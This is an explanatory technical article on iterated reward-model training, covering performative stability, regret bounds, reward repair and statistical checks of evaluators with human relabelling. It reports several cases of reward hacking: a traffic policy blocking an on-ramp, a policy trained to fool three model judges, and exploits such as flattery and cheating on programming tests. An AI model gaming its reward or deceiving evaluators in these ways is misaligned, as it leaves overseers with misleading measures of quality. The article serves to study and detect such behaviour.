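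The paper's experiments are better evidence that old data help. In a simulation of credit scoring, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by applicants' reactions, especially in the early rounds. Using more rounds helped further, but by less each time. The simulation doesn't show how much old data would help a reward model, because a reward model's feedback may be of a different kind.

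### Choosing at random between reward models

When the sensitivity is too high for the theorem to apply, finding a stable model can be hard even if one exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, cite a proof that the problem is then PPAD-hard. This means that an efficient method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method.

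They avoid this difficulty by letting the developer choose at random between several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. In the example where the outcome flips at one half, no single prediction is stable. But if the developer chooses with equal probability between one half and a number just below it, the outcomes are equal numbers of zeros and ones, and no single prediction does appreciably better on those data.

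Stable mixtures always exist for convex losses, however abruptly the data change in response to the model. An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), shows how to find one by learning continually from new data. This works if the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture gives equal weight to every model the learner has used.

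The newer method needs far fewer deployments when the developer wants high accuracy, but the number needed grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. In iterated RLHF, each deployment means training a policy against the reward model and labelling its responses. Even the smallest reward models in Wolf's experiments had 70 million parameters, so the method is practical only if the developer adjusts a handful of them. Another obstacle is that the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

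### What "Retraining Seeks Stable Signals" adds

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is a mixture of two parts:

$$\alpha f^*(x) + b\,h(x).$$

The stable signal $f^*$ doesn't depend on the model, $h$ is the prediction in use, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. In one of his examples, the outcome is how long people watch a video. The stable signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time.

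Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Each refit then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges whenever $|b| < 1 + \delta$. The developer can therefore offset feedback of any strength with a large enough δ. The divergent case from before has α and $f^*$ equal to 1 and $b$ equal to 1.2. With δ = 1, the fits are 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and 1.09, and they approach 1.25.

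The limit is a positive multiple of $f^*$, so it ranks the alternatives correctly, but its scale depends on δ. A reward model's scale matters when there is a KL penalty, so the developer would have to reset the scale with human labels. Hardt also considers rescaling the predictions to a fixed size after every round. If $b$ is positive, the predictions then converge to the direction of $f^*$ however large $b$ is, unless the first prediction points in exactly the opposite direction.

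His formulas also show that a stable predictor can be badly wrong. Without the penalty, the stable point is $\alpha f^*/(1-b)$. When $b$ is greater than 1, this is a negative multiple of the signal, so the only stable predictor ranks all the alternatives in reverse order.

For a reward model with blind human labellers, $b$ is zero. Feedback of Hardt's kind appears when the reward model's scores influence the labels, as when it labels new responses itself. Hardt analyses a closely related loop, in which a language model trains on a mixture of real text and its own output. The same algebra applies to a reward model if it draws some of its labels from its own predicted probabilities and fits the mixture exactly. If people supply 10% of the labels in each round, the remaining error is multiplied by 0.9 per round, so it falls to about a tenth after 22 rounds.

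Keeping all the old machine-generated labels makes convergence much slower. The error after $t$ rounds is then roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds. Old human labels don't cause this problem, because they contain none of the reward model's errors. A developer who pools labels from several rounds should therefore record which ones came from people, and can safely discard the rest.

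The results above assume that data is unlimited, that the model can fit the best prediction for each input separately, and that no kind of input ever disappears from the data. Hardt also proves convergence for a linear model that takes one small step after each new sample, with the steps gradually shrinking. That proof requires the average outcome to be linear in the model's features and the inputs to keep varying in every direction. A policy whose responses become too uniform could violate the condition on inputs in either case.

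### Stable does not mean good

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a true reward of 1 and B with a true reward of 2. The reward model scores A correctly at 1 but B at 0. A policy trained without a penalty gives only A, so every labelled pair compares A with A and the labels contain no information about B. Refitting can return the same scores indefinitely, while the policy continues to earn one point less true reward per response than it could. The reward model is performatively stable because it makes no avoidable errors on the responses its policy produces.

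The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it requires a strongly convex loss, and here the loss is the same for every possible score of B. Adding a quadratic penalty on the scores would create a unique best fit, but the penalty rather than people's judgements would then determine B's score.

Overrated responses are easier to correct. If the reward model had scored B at 3 when its true reward was 0, the policy would have produced B, and people could have marked it down once they saw it next to something better. Retraining on the policy's own responses therefore tends to reveal the errors that training exploits and miss those that make the policy avoid good responses. Gold scores that stop falling from round to round show that exploitation is under control, but not how much better the policy could be.

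With a KL penalty, the policy still produces B occasionally. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives B 27% of the time, and 39% of the labelled pairs contain one of each, so labellers will quickly correct the score. If β is 0.1, only about one pair in 11,000 contains both. At 1,000 labels per round, as in Wolf's experiments, the developer would wait about 11 rounds for one such pair, and labellers disagree too often for one comparison to be enough. The exact theory assumes unlimited labels, so it would count this error as corrected after one round.

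Stable models can be poor for other reasons too. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) study a case where the prediction changes both the average and the spread of the outcomes. Retraining matches the prediction to the average but ignores the prediction's effect on the spread. If raising the prediction by 1 raises both the average and the standard deviation by 0.5, the stable model's loss is twice the lowest possible. For strongly convex losses that don't change too quickly with the data, Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable model and the model with the lowest loss on its own data. The bound is proportional to the sensitivity, so it is again useful only when the feedback is weak.

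For a reward model, even the lowest loss on responses from the policy trained on it would be the wrong goal. The loss measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between two responses, and those choices are easiest to predict when one response is excellent and the other is terrible. A reward model could therefore have a lower loss if the policy trained on it writes both kinds. The developer wants a policy that writes only excellent responses, even though people's choices between them are hard to predict.

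Kabra and Patel also show that with a fixed number of samples per round, retraining never settles exactly. In their simplest case, the squared error levels off at

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{N(1-\mu^2)},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples per round, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and μ is the strength of the feedback. With 100 samples and a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.10 without feedback, 0.12 when μ is 0.5 and 0.32 when μ is 0.95. So a reward model that keeps changing slightly from round to round may simply have too few labels. Collecting more labels in each round, or penalising large moves away from the previous fit more heavily as time goes on, makes these fluctuations die out.

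More labels of the same kind would add little information about response B, because almost all of them would compare A with A. The developer has to deliberately make the policy produce B, even though the reward model scores it lower. This is known as exploration.

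## What do regret bounds promise when labels are collected throughout training?

A regret bound guarantees that a learner who keeps collecting labels will lose less and less true reward per round, on average, but not that any particular round, including the last, will produce a good policy. The bounds for preference learning also assume that the reward model can represent human judgement exactly, and some have constants so large that they are uninformative for a realistic number of labels.

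Regret is the true reward lost, summed over all the rounds, compared with using the best policy from the start. If $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_t)\big).$$

The policy that always gives response A, worth 1, instead of response B, worth 2, loses 1 point per round, so its regret after $T$ rounds is $T$. A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$. For example, if regret is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round is at most $10/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1 after 100 rounds, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. A learner that never tries B will eventually exceed any sublinear bound.

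### Optimism

A learner can find B by giving uncertain responses the benefit of the doubt. Suppose again that every true reward lies within an allowance $u$ of its score. The pessimistic method subtracts the allowance from the score, while an optimistic one adds it, so $\pi_t$ is the policy with the highest average of $\hat r + u$. Then

$$J^*(\pi^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r + u] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r + u] \;\le\; J^*(\pi_t) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[u].$$

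The loss in a round is therefore at most twice the average allowance on the responses the policy produces. People label those responses next, which shrinks their allowance, so a round with a large loss must also produce informative labels.

Suppose A scores 1 with an allowance of 0.1, and B scores 0 with an allowance of 2.5. Adding the allowance to the score gives an optimistic value of 1.1 for A and 2.5 for B, so the policy gives B, and the labels show that B is worth 2. If B had been worth −1, the learner would have lost 2 points in each round that used it, until the labels pulled B's optimistic value below A's.

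The square root follows from the same argument. If $n$ labels on a response shrink its allowance to $c/\sqrt{n}$, the losses over $T$ rounds and $K$ possible responses add up to at most $4c\sqrt{KT}$. With $c = 1$, ten responses and 100,000 rounds, that is 4,000 points in total, or 0.04 per round. A language model has far too many possible responses for this bound to be useful. Most of the theorems therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A label on one response then provides information about others, and the bound depends on $d$ instead of $K$.

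### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function that a person has written and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), is for control problems such as traffic management, where a policy produces a trajectory, or sequence of situations and actions. The corrected reward is $\hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g$, where $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the written reward and $g$ is a neural network's correction, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

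1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the corrected reward.
2. This policy and a fixed reference policy each produce some trajectories.
3. A labeller compares the first policy's trajectories with the reference policy's.
4. The method refits $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far.

PBRR uses the reference policy only to supply trajectories for comparison, and doesn't penalise the policy being trained for moving away from it. The reference can be poor, and results were largely unchanged when it was a randomly initialised network.

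The refit in the fourth step minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1\,\mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second term discourages corrections to either trajectory in $\mathcal{D}^+$, the set of pairs that the written reward already ranks as the labeller does. The third term discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory, $\tau_w$, in the remaining pairs, $\mathcal{D}^-$. In practice, both λ weights shrink as the number of pairs in $\mathcal{D}^+$ grows.

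Suppose the written reward gives 5 to the policy's trajectory and 2 to the reference's, but the labeller prefers the reference's. The refit could lower the policy's score or raise the reference's. The third term penalizes raising the reference's score, so the refit mostly lowers the policy's. Raising the reference's score would teach the next policy to copy the reference, as happened in a grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes. Without the two extra terms, the policy began visiting the squares that the reference visited and ignored tomatoes elsewhere.

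An update that lowers the scores only of behaviour that lost a comparison leaves the scores of untried behaviour unchanged. If the written reward tends to overrate behaviour, this works much like optimism, because the policy keeps trying whatever still has a high score.

Refitting a written reward to comparisons with a reference policy can fail when the written reward underrates the best option. Suppose the written reward scores four options at 4, 3, 2 and 1, their true rewards are 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the reference policy always picks the third. The first policy picks the first option and loses the comparison, so the refit lowers that option's score below 2. The next policy picks the second option and wins. The written reward already ranked that pair correctly, so the refit changes nothing, and no policy ever tries the fourth option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example.

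For such cases, PBRR has an optional fallback, controlled by a constant $C_1$. The method keeps a set of the policies that could still be the best, given the labels so far, and finds the two policies in this set whose difference is most uncertain. It compares these two instead of the current and reference policies if either of the latter has dropped out of the set, or if the difference between the latter is at most $1/C_1$ times as uncertain. Setting $C_1$ to zero turns the fallback off.

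### The regret bound for reward repair

With the fallback on, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

$$C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{d} + BW\sqrt{d}\,\big)\sqrt{Td},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that a trajectory's true reward is linear in $d$ known features, that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the developer knows how actions change the situation. $W$ and $B$ limit the sizes of the weights and of the feature vectors, and $\lambda$ is a regularisation constant. A second theorem covers unknown dynamics, but it adds terms that grow with the number of possible situations and actions.

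The constant κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible differences in reward. If one trajectory is far better than another, labellers almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. κ is about 4 when all trajectories are nearly equal in reward, and it grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the theorem on three small random tasks, each with six situations, three actions and four steps, where κ was about 405. No policy in these tasks can lose more than 12 points per round. With the published constants and $C_1 = 1$, the full formula allows an average loss of about 1,600 points per round after 50,000 rounds. The allowed average would fall below 12 only after roughly ten billion rounds.

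The fallback's uncertainty estimates never ruled out any of the 729 possible policies at the width the theorem prescribes, so the researchers used a much smaller width. Regret then grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ over the second half of training in all three tasks, and the best policy was never ruled out. The algorithm can therefore work far better than its bound suggests, although the theorem doesn't cover the version with the smaller width.

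The bound also provides little information about PBRR's main idea of comparing with a reference policy. In this theorem, the regret of a round is the average loss of the two policies compared. If the reference is 1 point worse than the best policy, every round that uses it adds at least half a point, so regret can stay sublinear only if the share of rounds that use the reference shrinks toward zero. The guarantee therefore comes mainly from the fallback, which follows earlier work by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee. With $C_1 = 1$, the method uses the fallback in every round.

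### When repair can't end below the reference

Another theorem in the paper covers PBRR without the fallback. It assumes that:

- Labels contain no errors, and labellers prefer the trajectory whose actions lose less true reward compared with optimal actions.
- Labellers compare every trajectory the current policy can produce with every trajectory the reference policy can produce.
- The corrected reward agrees with all the labels, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for it.
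- The two extra loss terms fade out, and all trajectories start from the same situation.

If a round then returns the same policy as the round before, that policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The policy therefore isn't reward hacking under the correlation-based definition, which requires it to do worse than the reference.

The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so none of its trajectories has any regret under that reward. The corrected reward agrees with all the labels, so no labeller can have preferred a reference trajectory to one of the policy's. The policy's worst trajectory is therefore at least as good as the reference's best. The same argument works if the policy matches any earlier one, because the method keeps all its labels. Under these assumptions, a policy worse than the reference can appear in at most one round.

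Language models can't meet the second condition. They give every possible response some probability, so people would have to compare the policy's responses with every possible text, including the best one. A policy that won or tied all those comparisons would already be optimal.

### How well repair worked

The main experiments tested PBRR without the fallback, so the regret bound doesn't apply to them. The theorem about the reference policy doesn't strictly apply either, because the simulated labels contained random errors. The four tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. Each written reward led to a recognisable failure. In the traffic task, for example, the policy raised the average speed by blocking an on-ramp so that no more cars could join the motorway.

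In the traffic and tomato tasks, each round compared each of 19 trajectories from one policy with each of 19 from the other, giving 361 labels. The insulin task used 1,521 labels per round and the lockdown task used 6,241. These counts overstate the amount of information, since the 361 labels describe only 38 trajectories.

After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in three tasks and as well as the best one in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the written reward. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten them all in all four tasks, and its policies were better than the reference in each. In the tomato task, an agent that learned its reward from scratch was still staying on a single tomato square after 1,800 labels.

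Doubling the label noise made PBRR worse in the tomato task. With the noise doubled, a labeller who had judged a given pair correctly 90% of the time did so only 75% of the time. In the insulin task, training a new policy for much longer on the corrected reward eventually lowered its true reward. PBRR also needs a written reward that contains some useful information. When it started from a random reward, it didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task.

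### Optimism for language models

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theory to the KL-penalised objective that developers use for language models. They point out that standard methods reach the best policy from a fixed dataset only if the data covers every kind of prompt and response. They prove guarantees for pessimistic learning from fixed data and for online learning in batches, assuming Bradley-Terry labels and a reward that is linear in known features. In their practical version, a second policy, the "enhancer", explores using variants of the main policy. The reference policy stays fixed at the starting model. Their 7-billion-parameter model won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

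Calculating an allowance for every response is hard with a large network. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain in detail, avoids this by adding optimism to the reward model's loss. After each round, it chooses the reward model that minimises

$$\ell(r, \mathcal{D}_t) \;-\; \alpha\, J^{\star}(r;\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}).$$

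Here $\ell$ is the usual loss on all the labels collected so far. $J^\star$ is the largest gain over a fixed calibration policy that any policy could achieve if $r$ were the true reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. The weight α sets the strength of the optimism. Without the calibration policy, adding a constant to all the reward model's scores would increase $J^\star$.

In the example with responses A and B, where the labels contain no information about B, the extra term favours a high score for B, which leads the policy to try it. VPO doesn't need a separate reward model, because the same objective can be written as the direct preference optimisation loss plus a term that pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's responses.

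Chen and colleagues list exploratory preference optimisation (Xie and colleagues, 2024) among several methods that add a similar term. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it pairs responses as PBRR does, comparing the current policy with a reference. They describe the practical gains from such approximate forms of optimism in language models as modest.

The regret bound for VPO is of the order of

$$e^{\,2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}\,\sqrt{k\,d\,T},$$

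where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward weights and $k$ is the largest ratio between a response's probabilities under the calibration and reference policies. Regret here includes the KL penalty, so it measures the distance from the best penalised policy.

The exponential factor makes the bound very loose when the penalty is weak. Suppose $r_{\max}$ is 1, $k$ is 1 and the reward has 4,096 features, the number Liu and colleagues give for several models with 7 billion parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss falls below 1 point after about 1.7 million comparisons if β is 1, and after about 100 trillion if β is 0.1.

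Li and Yan (2025) reduce this problem by changing the sampling. Their version of VPO uses the current policy as the calibration policy and draws one response from it and one from the previous policy. For a fixed list of possible responses, they prove that regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with a constant that no longer depends exponentially on $r_{\max}/\beta$. The exponent is about 0.52 at β = 0.1, slightly worse than the 0.5 of square-root growth, and two thirds at β = 1.

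### Logarithmic regret

A KL penalty can also make learning faster. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with proving that regret in the penalised objective can grow as slowly as $\log T$. A short calculation shows why. If the policy is exactly optimal for the reward model's scores, its loss in the penalised objective is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r - r^*)}{2\beta},$$

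where the variance is over the policy's own responses and the errors are small compared with β. Halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter. The variance typically shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ as labels accumulate, and adding up $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy to a different response altogether, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

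A penalised policy explores automatically because it still gives underrated responses occasionally. Greedy sampling, which draws responses from the policy that is best for the current scores, can therefore find these responses without optimism, although this may take a very long time if the penalty is weak. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies greedy sampling without relying on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner's predictions can turn out wrong for a given class of reward functions.

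The faster rate is for low penalised regret, which is a less ambitious goal. In the length example with β at 0.36, the best penalised policy writes 133 words on average, although 200 would be ideal. A learner could therefore have zero penalised regret and still write summaries that are too short.

The table compares the results, ignoring logarithmic factors and numerical constants. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce the average loss per round to ε, at one comparison per round.

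| Result | Main assumptions | Regret | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR with fallback (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Known linear features, Bradley-Terry labels, known dynamics | About $C_1\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ if κ is large | $(C_1\kappa d/\varepsilon)^2$ |
| VPO (Chen and colleagues) | Known linear features, Bradley-Terry labels, exact optimisation | $e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}\sqrt{kdT}$ | $e^{4r_{\max}+2r_{\max}/\beta}\,kd/\varepsilon^2$ |
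| VPO with changing calibration (Li and Yan) | Fixed list of responses | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, times a polynomial factor | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\beta+2}$, times a polynomial factor |
| Logarithmic regret (Zhao and colleagues) | KL penalty in the objective | $\log T$, times a problem-dependent factor | $1/\varepsilon$, times a problem-dependent factor |

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

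If the reward model can't represent human judgement, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ however many labels people provide. Suppose summaries in the length example can be 50 to 350 words long and there is no KL penalty. A straight-line reward model scores highest at one end of that range, unless its slope is zero. Both ends have a true reward of 1.75, compared with 4 at 200 words, so the policy loses 2.25 points in every round. Optimism doesn't help, because the optimistic model is also a straight line.

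The assumption of known features partly matches practice. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of features. But developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. The linear theorems would apply to a reward model whose other layers stay fixed, provided the features they produce can express the true reward.

The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear reward models. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that an earlier bound on the parameter error includes a term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. They remove that term, but their bound requires the labelled pairs to provide information about every parameter. Each pair provides information about only one direction in parameter space, so a reward model with 70 million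 parameters would need at least 70 million pairs. Their theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward.

The two main theorems about PBRR make different assumptions about labellers. In the regret theorem, labellers compare total rewards and make Bradley-Terry errors. In the theorem about the reference policy, they judge how good the actions were and never make a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices between short clips fit the second kind of comparison better, but say it is unclear whether this holds for whole trajectories. Groups of labellers with different preferences may fit neither description. All these theorems assume that the true reward stays the same, so their guarantees do not cover changes in the human standard.

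Exact optimisation is another obstacle. The researchers could check all 729 policies in the small tasks, but they turned the fallback off for the larger ones because, they say, finding the policies that could still be best is intractable without further restrictions. The VPO theorem similarly assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of its loss, which training a large network doesn't guarantee.

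### A good total can hide bad rounds

Suppose every assumption holds and regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, the total loss is at most 100 points, or 0.01 per round on average. The bound allows the learner to lose 0.01 in every round, or to lose a full point in each of 100 rounds, possibly the last 100, and nothing in the rest. Optimistic learners have some bad rounds by design, because they find out that an uncertain response is poor by trying it.

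A bad round may do little harm if only labellers see the responses, but it matters more if the developer releases each new policy to users, as Meta did with its character chat model. A round's regret is also an average over prompts, so it can be low even when the policy fails seriously on a few of them.

A developer who wants to release a single policy can't rely on the latest one. Releasing the policy from a randomly chosen round is safer, because its expected loss equals the average loss across rounds, which is 0.01 in this example. The chance of choosing a policy with a loss above 0.1 is then at most 10%. This works only if the developer has saved the policy from every round.

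## How can human relabelling test an evaluator before training relies on it?

A developer can test an evaluator by having people choose between responses in a random sample of pairs from the current policy, then counting how often the evaluator makes the same choices. About 740 pairs are enough to measure this agreement to within 5 percentage points. Unlike a regret bound, the result applies to one specific round and doesn't assume that the reward model can represent human judgement. But labellers also make mistakes, and the result becomes less informative as the policy changes.

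### How many pairs to label

The developer draws prompts in the proportions that training will use, samples two responses to each from the current policy, and shows them to a labeller in random order without their scores. Let $A$ be the evaluator's true rate of agreement with labellers on such pairs, and $\hat A$ the rate in a sample of $n$ independent pairs. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P\big(|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

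For the estimate to have at most a 5% chance of being more than ε = 0.05 from the true rate, $n$ has to be at least 738, whatever the true rate is. The usual normal approximation gives 385 pairs at most, but its 95% confidence level is only approximate. Each pair should have its own prompt, because ten pairs from one prompt provide less information than ten pairs from ten prompts.

A developer who plans 20 checks and wants all of them to be right with 95% confidence can allow each one a 0.25% chance of error. Each check then needs 1,337 pairs, less than twice as many as a single check at 95% confidence, because the number grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

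These samples measure common errors well but rare ones badly. A sample of 738 pairs has a 48% chance of missing a kind of response that appears in one in 1,000 pairs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in the sample, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.4%.

### Checking while the labels arrive

Labels usually arrive over days, and a developer may want to stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable when used this way. If the developer calculates a 95% interval after each of 20 equal batches, the chance that at least one misses the true rate is about 25%.

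A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the evaluator's true rate of agreement with people with 95% probability, however often the developer checks the results. Developers can build one from imaginary bets. To test the claim that the evaluator agrees with people on at least 80% of pairs, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which grows by 50% at each disagreement and shrinks by 12.5% at each agreement. If the true rate is 80%, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, and above 80% the gambler loses on average. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to one in 20. The developer can reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units, which typically takes about 106 labels if the true rate is 70%. To build the full confidence sequence, the developer runs similar bets against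 every possible rate and keeps the rates that no bet has rejected.

### Using a model judge to save labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judgements from a language model. Let $Y$ be 1 if the evaluator and a person choose the same response and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the evaluator and a separate model judge choose the same response. With model judgements on $N$ unlabelled pairs and human labels on $n$ others, the estimate is

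$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j).$$

The second term corrects the judge's bias. For example, an evaluator might agree with the judge on 84% of 50,000 unlabelled pairs. On the labelled pairs, it might agree with the judge 83% of the time but with people only 71% of the time. That gap is 12 percentage points, so the estimated agreement with people is 84 − 12, or 72%.

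How many labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's result and the human one. With plenty of unlabelled pairs and the best weight on the judge's terms, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, the level at which it would save up to 40% of the labels, and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software does not run with fewer than 15 human labels.

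Many judges may agree with people too weakly to qualify. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of comparisons. If people and the judge each choose either response half of the time, the squared correlation between their choices (ρ²) is only 0.13. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge's labels mainly there.

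Skipping the correction is risky even with a good judge. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. A large set of judge scores gives a very narrow interval, so even a small bias can put the true value outside it.

Humans also have to label responses from the current policy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a policy against three model judges together. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's true accuracy didn't change. The rate at which a judge not used in training was fooled also rose, from 56% to 85%. A correction based on that judge's bias before training would have been far off for the new answers.

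### Choosing what to relabel

Most labels in a random sample go to ordinary responses. A developer looking for exploitation may prefer to label suspicious responses, and researchers have proposed several ways to find them.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to find responses that a fixed reward model overrates and a second, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. They tested the auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with nearly identical rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The auditor's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. An auditor trained on flattery also detected excessive length well, and vice versa, but transfer between either of those and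 cheating on programming tests was poor.

The paper uses the auditor to reduce rewards during training and involves no human relabelling, so using it to choose responses for people to judge would be a new application. If 2% of responses are exploits and the auditor misclassifies 7% of exploits and 7% of other responses, which is typical of its published error rates, about 21% of the responses it flags will be exploits, about ten times the rate in a random sample. But the auditor reads the activations of one particular reward model, so the developer would have to retrain it, or at least test it again, after every update to that model.

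In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts between the reward model and the policy before reinforcement learning. They standardise the reward scores and the policy's log-probabilities across several responses to the same prompt, then select the responses where the two differ most for labelling. A high score for an improbable response matters because training will make that response more common. Labelling the selected responses raised the average gold reward on a helpfulness task from −2.32 to 3.36, while labelling the same number of randomly chosen responses raised it to 1.03. Models, rather than people, supplied these labels. The method misses flawed responses that both the policy and the reward model favour, because they produce no conflict.

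Labels chosen in any of these ways give a distorted average unless the developer reweights them. For example, suppose a detector flags 5% of pairs, and the evaluator is wrong on 60% of flagged pairs and 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 12.5%, but if people label 400 pairs from each group, the raw error rate in the sample is 35%. Inverse-probability weighting divides each label by the chance that the developer would select that pair, which restores the correct average.

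Oversampling doesn't necessarily make that average more precise. In this example, the standard error is 1.4 points with oversampling, compared with 1.2 points for a random sample of 800. The estimate of the overall rate is most precise when only about 63 of the 800 labels go to flagged pairs. Labelling 400 flagged pairs is worthwhile if the developer wants to know the error rate among flagged pairs, because it gives an estimate about three times as precise as a random sample would.

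*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines betting, model judges and weighting. Its method sends items to people more often when the human label is harder to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to narrow the confidence sequence to a total width of 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to rank models, and can reduce the influence of an unhelpful judge almost to zero.

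The guarantee of Gao, Hu and colleagues holds even if the judges are inaccurate, but every item must have at least some minimum chance of getting a human label. The guarantee also assumes that all items come from one fixed distribution, so it fails if the policy keeps training while the labels arrive. A developer therefore has to sample from a saved copy of the policy.

A sensible approach is to split the relabelling budget between a random sample, to estimate the error rate, and a separate, targeted sample, to search for new kinds of error. Detectors learn from known exploits, so without the random sample a new kind of error could go unnoticed.

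### How labelling errors hide drift

Agreement with labellers differs from accuracy because labellers are sometimes wrong. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, the evaluator picks it with probability $a$, and a labeller picks it with probability $q$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = aq + (1-a)(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A - (1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

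If labellers are right 75% of the time, a fall in the evaluator's accuracy from 80% to 70% appears as a fall in agreement from 65% to 60%. Because the noise halves the change, measuring accuracy to within 5 points requires measuring agreement to within 2.5 points. This takes 2,952 pairs instead of 738. The gambler from the earlier example, betting against 65% when the true agreement is 60%, typically needs about 556 labels instead of 106.

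To estimate $q$, the developer can have two people judge some of the same pairs. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on Anthropic's public preference data, which gives a $q$ of about 75%. The 50 participants in Wu's own study agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time, which gives a $q$ of about 67%.

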